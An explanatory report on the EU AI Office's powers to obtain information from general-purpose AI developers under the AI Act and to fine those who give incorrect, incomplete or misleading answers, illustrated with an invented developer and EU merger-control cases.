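# The EU AI Office's powers against AI developers that conceal information

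## The AI Office and the companies it supervises

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines.

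To use these powers sensibly, the Office has to judge how dangerous a model is, relying mainly on documents written by the company that sells it. The developer decides which tests to run, runs them, interprets the results and sends the Office a written account. The Office may be unable to tell from that account whether the developer ran a test badly, or ran one well and left it out.

In two cases in the months before the powers began, the Commission relied on what companies chose to offer. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but still had no access to it, as The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. At the end of July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them privately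 about hacking incidents involving their models before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission can now compel an answer, but the developers still do most of the testing.

### The Office's legal status

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models in Chapter V, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act's definition, which SpringLex reproduces in *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A fine or a demand for documents is therefore an act of the Commission, and a company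 contesting one must sue the Commission in the EU's courts.

The Office supervises "providers", the Act's word for companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place models on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation available to the Office for ten years. These rules matter because many of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and their staff and records are largely beyond the reach of European officials.

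### General-purpose models and models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the full definition, which applies however the provider releases the model. The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. This exclusion complicates supervision because a developer may learn most about a model's dangers before anyone outside the company can use it.

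Developers of a smaller class of models, those "with systemic risk", have extra duties. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

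Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach that total in about twelve days. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will meet it.

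A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks despite its size, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may change the threshold as technology develops.

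Classification thus begins with information that the provider holds. Few outsiders can count the operations in a private training run. A provider that understated that number could keep a model out of the stricter regime until the Commission had reason to check.

### The duties

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
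- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation or provide information to other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

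Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and document attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents, which are events causing harm of kinds that the law lists, and report them without undue delay;
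- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The words "developing, selling or using" mean that the duty to deal with risks covers development. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) points to a tension between this duty and the Act's exemptions for research before release. How the Commission resolves it will affect what a provider has to disclose about events inside its laboratory.

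### The Code of Practice

Most of these duties are broad. "Adequate" cybersecurity and "state of the art" evaluation, for example, could mean many things. The voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, sets out one way of meeting these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for the few with systemic-risk models. Providers that follow the safety chapter send the Office a Model Report on each such model's risks, tests and safeguards. Press reports sometimes mention the Code together with a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories.

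The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign any of it. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

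Signing the Code has less legal effect than early coverage suggested. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) described the benefit as legal certainty, which companies that declined would not receive. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, the legislators wrote that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. With such a presumption, the Commission would have to treat a provider that followed the Code as compliant until it had evidence to the contrary. Without one, following the Code is only good evidence of compliance. Nor is breaking a promise in the Code an infringement in itself, and the Commission would have to show that the provider had breached the Act.

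Signing the Code of Practice changes how the Commission supervises a company. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. Companies that have not signed must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

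This arrangement rewards openness, but it also gives signatories some trust before anyone has checked their reports. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the discretion codes and standards leave to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but they then lose the favourable treatment and remain bound by every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

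### When the rules apply

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps both dates.

In the year between, providers releasing new models had to comply, and those with systemic-risk models had to notify the Office. The Commission expected them to work informally with the Office's technical staff, according to its guidelines as reposted in Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission could not yet use formal demands or fines against a provider that withheld information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on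 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. This later deadline applies to each model separately, so a developer may already have to meet the full set of duties for its newest model while an older one, still on sale, remains in the transition period.

### Models, systems and national authorities

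The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. If one company supplies both, different parts of the Act apply to each.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products in each member state, supervise most AI systems, but they cannot enforce Chapter V against the provider of a model. They may ask the Commission to use its powers over models if they need that help to do their own work (Article 88(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*).

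The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, changed part of this division of responsibility. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. The Office is also responsible for systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

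| What is under supervision | Who supervises it | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission, through the AI Office | Articles 88 to 94 |
| Systems from the model's own developer or its group, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement | The AI Office | Articles 75 to 75d |
| Systems within very large online platforms and search engines | The AI Office | Articles 75 to 75d |
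| Most other systems | National authorities | National enforcement under the Act |
| Systems used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |

The Omnibus changed little for models themselves. It kept the rules on classification and duties in Articles 51 to 55, the enforcement powers in Articles 88 to 94 and the 2027 deadline for older models. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, and it requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. It also added a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

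The Office's new powers over systems are considerably stronger than its powers over models in one respect. Under Article 75a, its officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to keep documents. In a case about a model, the Office has no right under Articles 88 to 94 to enter premises.

It is unclear how far the stronger powers could help in such a case. The Commission may use information gathered under Article 75a only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which is broad enough to include the rules on models. If officials inspecting a chatbot found test results that the developer had left out of its reports on the underlying model, the Commission could apparently use them, but the inspection would still have to concern the chatbot.

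### The order in which the Commission can act

A case about a model normally starts with monitoring, which Article 89 assigns to the Office. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to Verdict, may send a qualified alert under Article 90 if it suspects a systemic risk. The Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission may send a formal request for information under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it may ask the provider to make changes, reduce risk or withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 94 protects the provider's procedural rights, and the provider can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine.

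The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only after it has asked for information and found the answers insufficient. It can evaluate a model for systemic risk without this step. It can also fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer to a request for information, even if it never evaluates the model.

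## What developers must report about their own safety work

The AI Office receives much of its information about a model without making a formal demand. The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission that the model is coming and to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice adds two longer documents: a Safety and Security Framework, in which a company explains how it manages risk across its models, and a Model Report on each model. The Act requires neither, so the Office can expect them only from companies that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full.

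Developers must send all these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's web page on its guidelines for providers. They also talk to the Office informally. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and that it expected these to intensify after August 2026.

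An invented developer, Tarn Labs, can illustrate the timetable. Tarn has signed the Code and plans to release a model called Tarn 4 in the EU on 14 June 2027. (The dates ignore public holidays.)

### Notifying the Commission

Providers usually know that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations well before it does. Training takes considerable planning, and companies allocate computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two weeks for notifying the Commission can therefore start before training does.

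The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to estimate training computation from the hardware or from the model's architecture. This computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of training examples.

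Sending arguments against the classification with the notice does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's FAQ. If it accepts them, the duties end when it tells the provider of its decision.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It may also designate a model it discovers without receiving a notice. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the threshold is under review, so the number of notices could change. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

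Tarn's board approves the training plan for Tarn 4 on 11 January 2027. The planned run exceeds the compute threshold, so Tarn must notify the Commission by 25 January. Tarn estimates the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they will run, and sends the Commission the result. The Office can check the multiplication, but it relies on Tarn for the numbers. It also relies on Tarn to send the notice. Without one, the Office might not hear of the model until its release.

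### The Safety and Security Framework

A Framework describes how a company decides whether the risks from a model are acceptable. For each risk, such as cyber offence, the company normally defines "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of capability that call for particular safeguards. The company chooses the tiers, although they must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The Framework must also cover:

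- the points during a model's life at which the company will run quick, lighter tests;
- when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed;
- who in the company is responsible for managing risk;
- how the company will update the Framework.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, drafted its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

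The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. The Framework is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the five days start when management signs off.

After release, the company must assess the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The assessment must record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. The Code requires the company to send the Office the Framework and its updates, but does not require it to send the assessment. The Office may therefore have to request the assessment to learn where a company departed from its Framework.

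Tarn confirms its Framework on 22 February and sends it by 1 March. A model reaches one of the Framework's cyber tiers if it can break into a small company's network without human help. The Office can object that this tier is too lenient, but it cannot tell from the Framework whether Tarn 4 has reached the tier, because Tarn runs the tests during training and interprets the results itself.

### The Model Report

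The Model Report contains the company's evidence about a particular model and its case for releasing it. It must include:

- estimates of the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, with a comparison between the risks when safeguards are in place and the risks when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities;
- all test results relevant to understanding those risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests and how it drew out the model's abilities;
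- all the safety and security measures, how they meet the Code's requirements and the limitations of the safety measures;
- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margin, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company decided to proceed.

The report also describes the model's architecture and training in general terms, its intended behaviour, and how the company uses it to develop or test other models. It must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

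The Code requires the company to give the Office some test samples to check against its summary. For every relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and enough further samples if the Office asks for them. It must also include any examples that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

The company must give the Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The Code does not require the company to send the report earlier or to wait for the Office's approval. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report only has to contain the case for release and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, so the detailed test results could arrive three weeks after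 customers start using the model.

A company may redact the Office's copy only where national security laws require it. It may not withhold trade secrets, since Article 78 of the Act requires the Office to keep the information confidential. The exception covers any national security law that binds the company, and the text does not restrict it to EU law. An American developer could apparently rely on American secrecy rules, for example to remove details of a test involving classified weapons information. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail to the extent their size and capacity make this necessary.

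Tarn sends its report on 14 June, the day it releases Tarn 4. Its staff ran 34 cyber tests, but the report covers 31, because they decided that software faults had made the other three meaningless. The Office can study the 31 results and the samples. It has to trust Tarn that the three tests were faulty, that staff chose the samples at random and that they tried hard to get the best performance out of the model. If the report does not mention the three tests, the Office has no obvious reason to ask about them. (Whether the omission is an offence depends on separate rules about false and incomplete information.)

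### When outside evaluators must take part

Signatories must test their models internally and also have independent external evaluators test them. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and free to reach their own conclusions. They also need relevant expertise and adequate information security. The company chooses them and must explain its choice in the Model Report.

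It must also give them adequate access, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

A company does not need external evaluators before release in two cases. One is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but found no qualified evaluators. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

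The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new model with a reference model that it considers safe, and must satisfy three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the systemic risk;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
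- it knows of no other difference, and has no other reasonable grounds, suggesting a material increase in risk.

The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as a reference even if the Office has never received a Model Report on it. In either case, the company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

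This comparison removes the need for outside testing before release. It can also excuse the company from giving evaluators free access afterwards, publishing a summary of the Model Report and sending updates every six months. The company makes the comparison using its own benchmark results and must justify the exception in the Model Report. The Office can challenge that reasoning, but a weak set of tests could make a more dangerous model look no more capable than the old one.

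When outside evaluators take part, they may tell the Office directly what access and resources they received. The developer must attach any available reports from them, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

Tarn 4 scores well above its predecessor, so Tarn cannot use the exception. Tarn hires an outside team for the cyber tests and gives the team 20 business days. The team can report that it had too little computing power or that the model refused too many requests, but it still depends on Tarn to supply the right version of the model and to disclose relevant results from earlier tests.

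### What the public can read

The public receives much less information than the Office does. Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose disclosure would make the safeguards less effective.

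This limits how much outsiders can help the Office check a report. An academic who had seen unexpected behaviour in Tarn 4 could compare it with Tarn's published summary, but not with the unredacted test results. If the summary left out the relevant test, the academic and the Office might both fail to realise that the academic's observations conflicted with the test results.

Research after release may fill part of the gap. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. They also may not use their disclosure policies to delay publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally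 necessary.

### Updates after release

A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. This could be a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident, or a better method of testing. A near miss, meaning an event that could have become a serious incident, can also require an update.

If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. In other cases, it should finish both within a reasonable time. The company must give the Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it, although it can use the same 15-day delay as for the original report.

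A company must also provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every systemic risk.

Six months between updates may be too long for models that act on their own for extended periods. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not let regulators adequately supervise AI agents or intervene when necessary. A change could trigger an earlier update, but only if the company recognises that the change matters.

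In August, Tarn gives Tarn 4 a tool for controlling other software. Its engineers decide that this does not materially change the risks, so Tarn releases the tool without updating its report. The next regular update is due by 14 December. Until then, the Office relies on Tarn's judgement that the tool was a minor addition, and may not know that Tarn had to make that judgement.

### Serious incidents

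The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the initial report that vary with the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
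| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. They apply even if the involvement was indirect, or if the company has not confirmed a link but considers one reasonably likely. They allow for exceptional circumstances.

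The initial report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. A root-cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company provides this information to the best of its knowledge, with any redactions that other EU laws require, and keeps its records for at least five years.

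The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Sending a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A separate duty under Article 73 covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not cover the reporting of incidents involving general-purpose models.

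The Code's commitment on incident reporting covers a model's entire life, including development before release. It does not require companies to report every near miss separately. A near miss may appear in an incident report as part of a pattern, or lead to an update of the Model Report, but the company decides whether it is important enough for either.

On 6 September, Tarn's security staff conclude that criminals probably used Tarn 4 to break into a hospital supplier's network. Tarn must send an initial report by 11 September and, if the incident remains unresolved, another within four weeks. A customer had complained about suspicious activity in August. The Office depends on Tarn to tell it when staff first suspected a link, and Tarn's internal messages may be the only evidence of that date. If the supplier had discovered the attack but not the use of Tarn 4, the Office might never have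 heard about the model's role from anyone else.

### Documents that stay with the developer

The company keeps much of the detail behind these reports until the Office asks for it. The table shows what the developer must do with each kind of information under the European Commission's *Article 53* and, for systemic-risk models, under the Code's safety chapter.

| Information | What the developer must do with it |
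|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | Keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request |
| Information for companies building products on the model | Make it available to those companies without waiting for the Office to ask |
| Copyright policy | Put it in place; Article 53 does not require the developer to send it to the Office |
| Summary of training content | Publish it, using the Office's template |
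| Detailed descriptions of architecture, tests and safeguards under the Code | Keep them for at least 10 years after release and give them to the Office on request |
| Records of key safety decisions and reasons for choosing particular methods under the Code | Keep track of them and provide them to the Office on request |

The Model Report and the technical documentation overlap, but the Office may need both. The Model Report describes a model's architecture at a high level, while the documentation held by the company describes it in detail and may also show how the company planned its tests.

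Under the rule on key decisions, a company does not have to keep those records in one place and may compile them when the Office asks. If the Office asked Tarn why it had discarded three cyber tests, Tarn could assemble an explanation from emails, meeting notes and test logs. The Office would depend on Tarn to find all the relevant records, including any that showed staff disagreeing with the decision.

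### Developers that have not signed the Code

A developer that has not signed the Code still has all its duties under the Act, including the notice and the serious-incident reports. It does not have to follow the Code's format for Frameworks and Model Reports, its fixed deadlines, or its rule on external evaluators.

Under *Article 55*, a company that does not follow the Code of Practice must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Like a Model Report, its report on these means goes through EU SEND. It could contain as much evidence as a Model Report, but the company has more freedom to decide what to include and how to organise it.

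xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, but that still commits it to providing Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports on the same terms as a company that signed the whole Code. Meta did not sign the Code. If it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it would have to notify the Office and report serious incidents under the Act, but the Office might have to ask for the individual test results.

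## What counts as concealing information

Article 101 of the AI Act lists the conduct for which the Commission may fine a provider. The Act has no offence called concealment, but points (a) and (b) of the article cover most of what people mean by the word. Point (a) covers infringements of "the relevant provisions" of the Act. Point (b) covers failing to comply with a formal request under Article 91 and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Points (c) and (d) deal with corrective measures and access to models. Under every point, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

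Whether a developer breaks the law by withholding information therefore depends on whether it had a duty to provide it and whether the Commission had asked for it. The invented developer Tarn Labs can illustrate the possibilities.

| What the developer does | Where it falls in Article 101(1) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent about something it has no duty to report | Nowhere | Tarn does not mention a near miss that has no bearing on its case for releasing Tarn 4 |
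| Breaks a standing duty to report | Point (a) | Tarn never notifies the Commission that Tarn 4 will pass the compute threshold |
| Fails to answer a request | Point (b), first part | Tarn ignores a request for its test logs |
| Gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Point (b), second part | The Office asks for every cyber test result, and Tarn sends 31 of 34 |

A provider may have to disclose information it could otherwise lawfully withhold if the Commission asks for it. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. For example, Tarn may leave a minor near miss out of its reports, but must disclose it if the AI Office requests a list of near misses.

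Standing duties, such as reporting serious incidents, apply without a request. Article 101 does not list the "relevant provisions", but they presumably include the articles that set out these duties. If Tarn's Model Report omitted a section that the Code requires, point (a) would apply only if Tarn had also breached the Act, for instance by failing to assess a systemic risk properly.

The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for false or incomplete answers. A provider that answers late, or answers a different question, may have failed to comply even if everything it wrote is true. A vague request weakens the Commission's position because the provider can say it did not know what the Commission wanted. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

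### Three fines in merger cases

No fine under Article 101 was publicly known by 4 December 2026. The closest guide to its wording is EU merger control, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Commission and wait for its approval. The Merger Regulation allows fines of up to 1% of turnover for companies that "intentionally or negligently" supply incorrect or misleading information. Like the AI Office, merger officials depend on companies for facts that outsiders cannot see.

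Facebook notified the European Commission in August 2014 that it planned to buy WhatsApp. It said in the notification, and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match users' Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

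The Commission described Facebook's breach as "at least negligent", and its *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* records the same degree of fault. The Commission counted the notification and the reply as separate infringements. It fined Facebook €110 million, taking into account the company's cooperation, including admitting the infringement and waiving its right to a hearing. The false statements had not affected the approval of the merger, because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible.

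General Electric (GE) made a simpler false statement. In January 2017 it notified the Commission that it planned to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. To judge whether GE might withhold blades from rival turbine makers, the Commission needed to understand GE's own plans for turbines. GE's most powerful offshore turbine produced 6 megawatts, and GE wrote that it was not developing a more powerful one. But it had written to potential customers about a new turbine the month before, and it was marketing a 12-megawatt model.

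Nine days after the notification, a customer exposed the error by writing to the Commission, unprompted, about GE's plans. The Commission then obtained more than 350 internal documents from GE. GE argued that its management had rejected the initial proposal in September 2016, but the documents showed that the project schedule had not changed afterwards. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019) treats the false statement as negligent. GE withdrew its notification, submitted a corrected one and received approval for the merger in March 2017. Two years later the Commission fined GE €52 million, according to Bloomberg's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info*.

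Sigma-Aldrich, an American chemicals company, left a research project out of its answer to the Commission. Merck, a German company, was buying Sigma-Aldrich for $17 billion, and the two companies had offered to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's laboratory chemicals business to win approval for the deal. The Commission asked whether Sigma-Aldrich had any research agreements with other companies related to those chemicals. It had one, for an "intelligent" bottle cap called iCap. Its staff identified the project as relevant in less than two hours and then decided not to disclose it.

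The Commission learned of iCap through a third party's complaint, according to Slaughter and May (2021). It later found an email in which an employee wrote that "we always tried to keep R&D out and were successful doing so". The European Commission's *Case M.8181* (2021) imposes a €7.5 million fine for three infringements, two in replies to requests and one in a formal submission. The Commission had also opened proceedings against Merck but dropped the allegations after hearings in 2020, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nothing but the truth* explains.

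Sigma-Aldrich's fine was the smallest of the three in euros, but it was larger than GE's as a share of turnover. It was about 0.36% of Sigma-Aldrich's 2014 turnover, compared with 0.05% of GE's in 2018. Sigma-Aldrich had committed three infringements instead of one, and the Commission had evidence that they were deliberate.

### Incorrect, misleading and incomplete

Under the Sigma-Aldrich decision, information is incorrect if it does not reflect reality. It is misleading if it is so incomplete that it would reasonably suggest to the Commission that the situation is different from what it is, even if each statement is accurate on its own.

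Merger law does not punish a company merely for giving incomplete information, as the European Commission expressly accepted in its Sigma-Aldrich decision. The AI Act, however, lists "incomplete" as a separate fault, so a developer could infringe the Act with a partial answer that deceived nobody.

Suppose the Office asks Tarn for the results of every cyber test on Tarn 4, including any that it discarded. Tarn could give several unsatisfactory answers about its 34 tests:

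- "We ran 31 tests" is incorrect.
- Sending 31 results with a note that three are missing is incomplete, but probably not misleading.
- "None of the 31 tests in our final set reached the danger level" is misleading if one of the discarded tests did reach it.

The law is less clear about how serious an error has to be. In merger cases, the EU's courts have required errors to be "material", meaning that they could significantly affect the Commission's assessment. Article 101 does not include this word, but it requires the Commission to respect proportionality when it sets a fine, and the Commission may decide not to impose one. A missing page in a 2,000-page reply could therefore be a technical infringement with no practical consequence.

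Disclosing the truth elsewhere does not necessarily correct a false answer. Sigma-Aldrich argued that it had disclosed iCap in presentations and in a list of assets excluded from the sale. The Commission replied that the correct information has to appear in the relevant part of the answer. If Tarn ran 34 tests but wrote that it had run 31, mentioning the other three in an appendix might not correct its answer.

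### Intentionally or negligently

The Commission does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive it. In merger cases, it applies the EU courts' test that a company is at fault if it "cannot be unaware" of the nature of its conduct, whether or not it knows that it is breaking the rules. In the Sigma-Aldrich case, the Commission asked whether the company knew, or must have known, that the information was important to the investigation and that its answers were incorrect or misleading.

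The Commission expects companies to be diligent. They must consider all the information available to them, tell the staff involved about their obligations and contact the Commission if they are unsure what these require. It expects more of experienced companies such as GE, which had notified many mergers. GE was also answering standard questions, and it had described its competitors' future turbines in detail, which showed that it understood what the Commission wanted to know about GE's own.

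A company can still be fined if it relied on bad legal advice, or if the truth would have led to the same decision. GE suggested that the European Commission should have asked more questions if it had doubts. The Commission answered that GE was responsible for providing correct information.

Evidence of deliberate deception can still make an infringement more serious. This evidence usually comes from documents written at the time. Merck and Sigma-Aldrich submitted statements from 63 witnesses, but the Commission gave more weight to emails that staff wrote before they knew of any investigation.

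The Commission will probably apply the test of fault from its merger cases to AI developers, since the AI Act also uses the words "intentionally or negligently". Developers can reasonably argue against copying the merger cases completely. Merger officials work to very short deadlines and have to rely on what companies tell them. The Commission's definition of "misleading" refers to this need for speed, but its investigations of AI models have no comparable timetable. However, the AI Office has to rely on companies at least as much, because only the developer has the full record of its tests.

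The other argument concerns scientific uncertainty. Whether GE had a larger turbine in development was a matter of fact. The probability that a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack is much harder to establish, and a careful developer may get it wrong. The merger notification form deals with this problem sensibly by requiring companies to identify their estimates as estimates, make them as accurate as they can and give only sincere opinions. A developer that did the same would have a good defence if its prediction was wrong, but not if it misreported the test results behind the prediction.

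The EU's Court of Justice will have the final word. It can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under Article 101.

### False statements that the Commission did not request

Tarn sends its Model Report to the Office without a formal request. If the report contains a false statement, the Commission may not be able to use point (b).

The wording of Article 101(1)(b) of the AI Act suggests that the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information even without a request. The provision refers to Article 91 only in the part about failing to comply with a request. The part about incorrect, incomplete or misleading information comes after "or" and doesn't mention a request. The Merger Regulation is more specific because it has separate rules for false information in notifications and similar submissions and for false replies to requests.

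There are also good arguments for a narrower reading that covers only requested information. Both parts belong to the same point, which begins with requests. Article 91 requires each request to warn the provider about fines for false information, and a provider that volunteers information receives no such warning. The European Commission's short summary of Article 101 mentions only "requested information or documents", although the Commission says its summaries are not legally binding.

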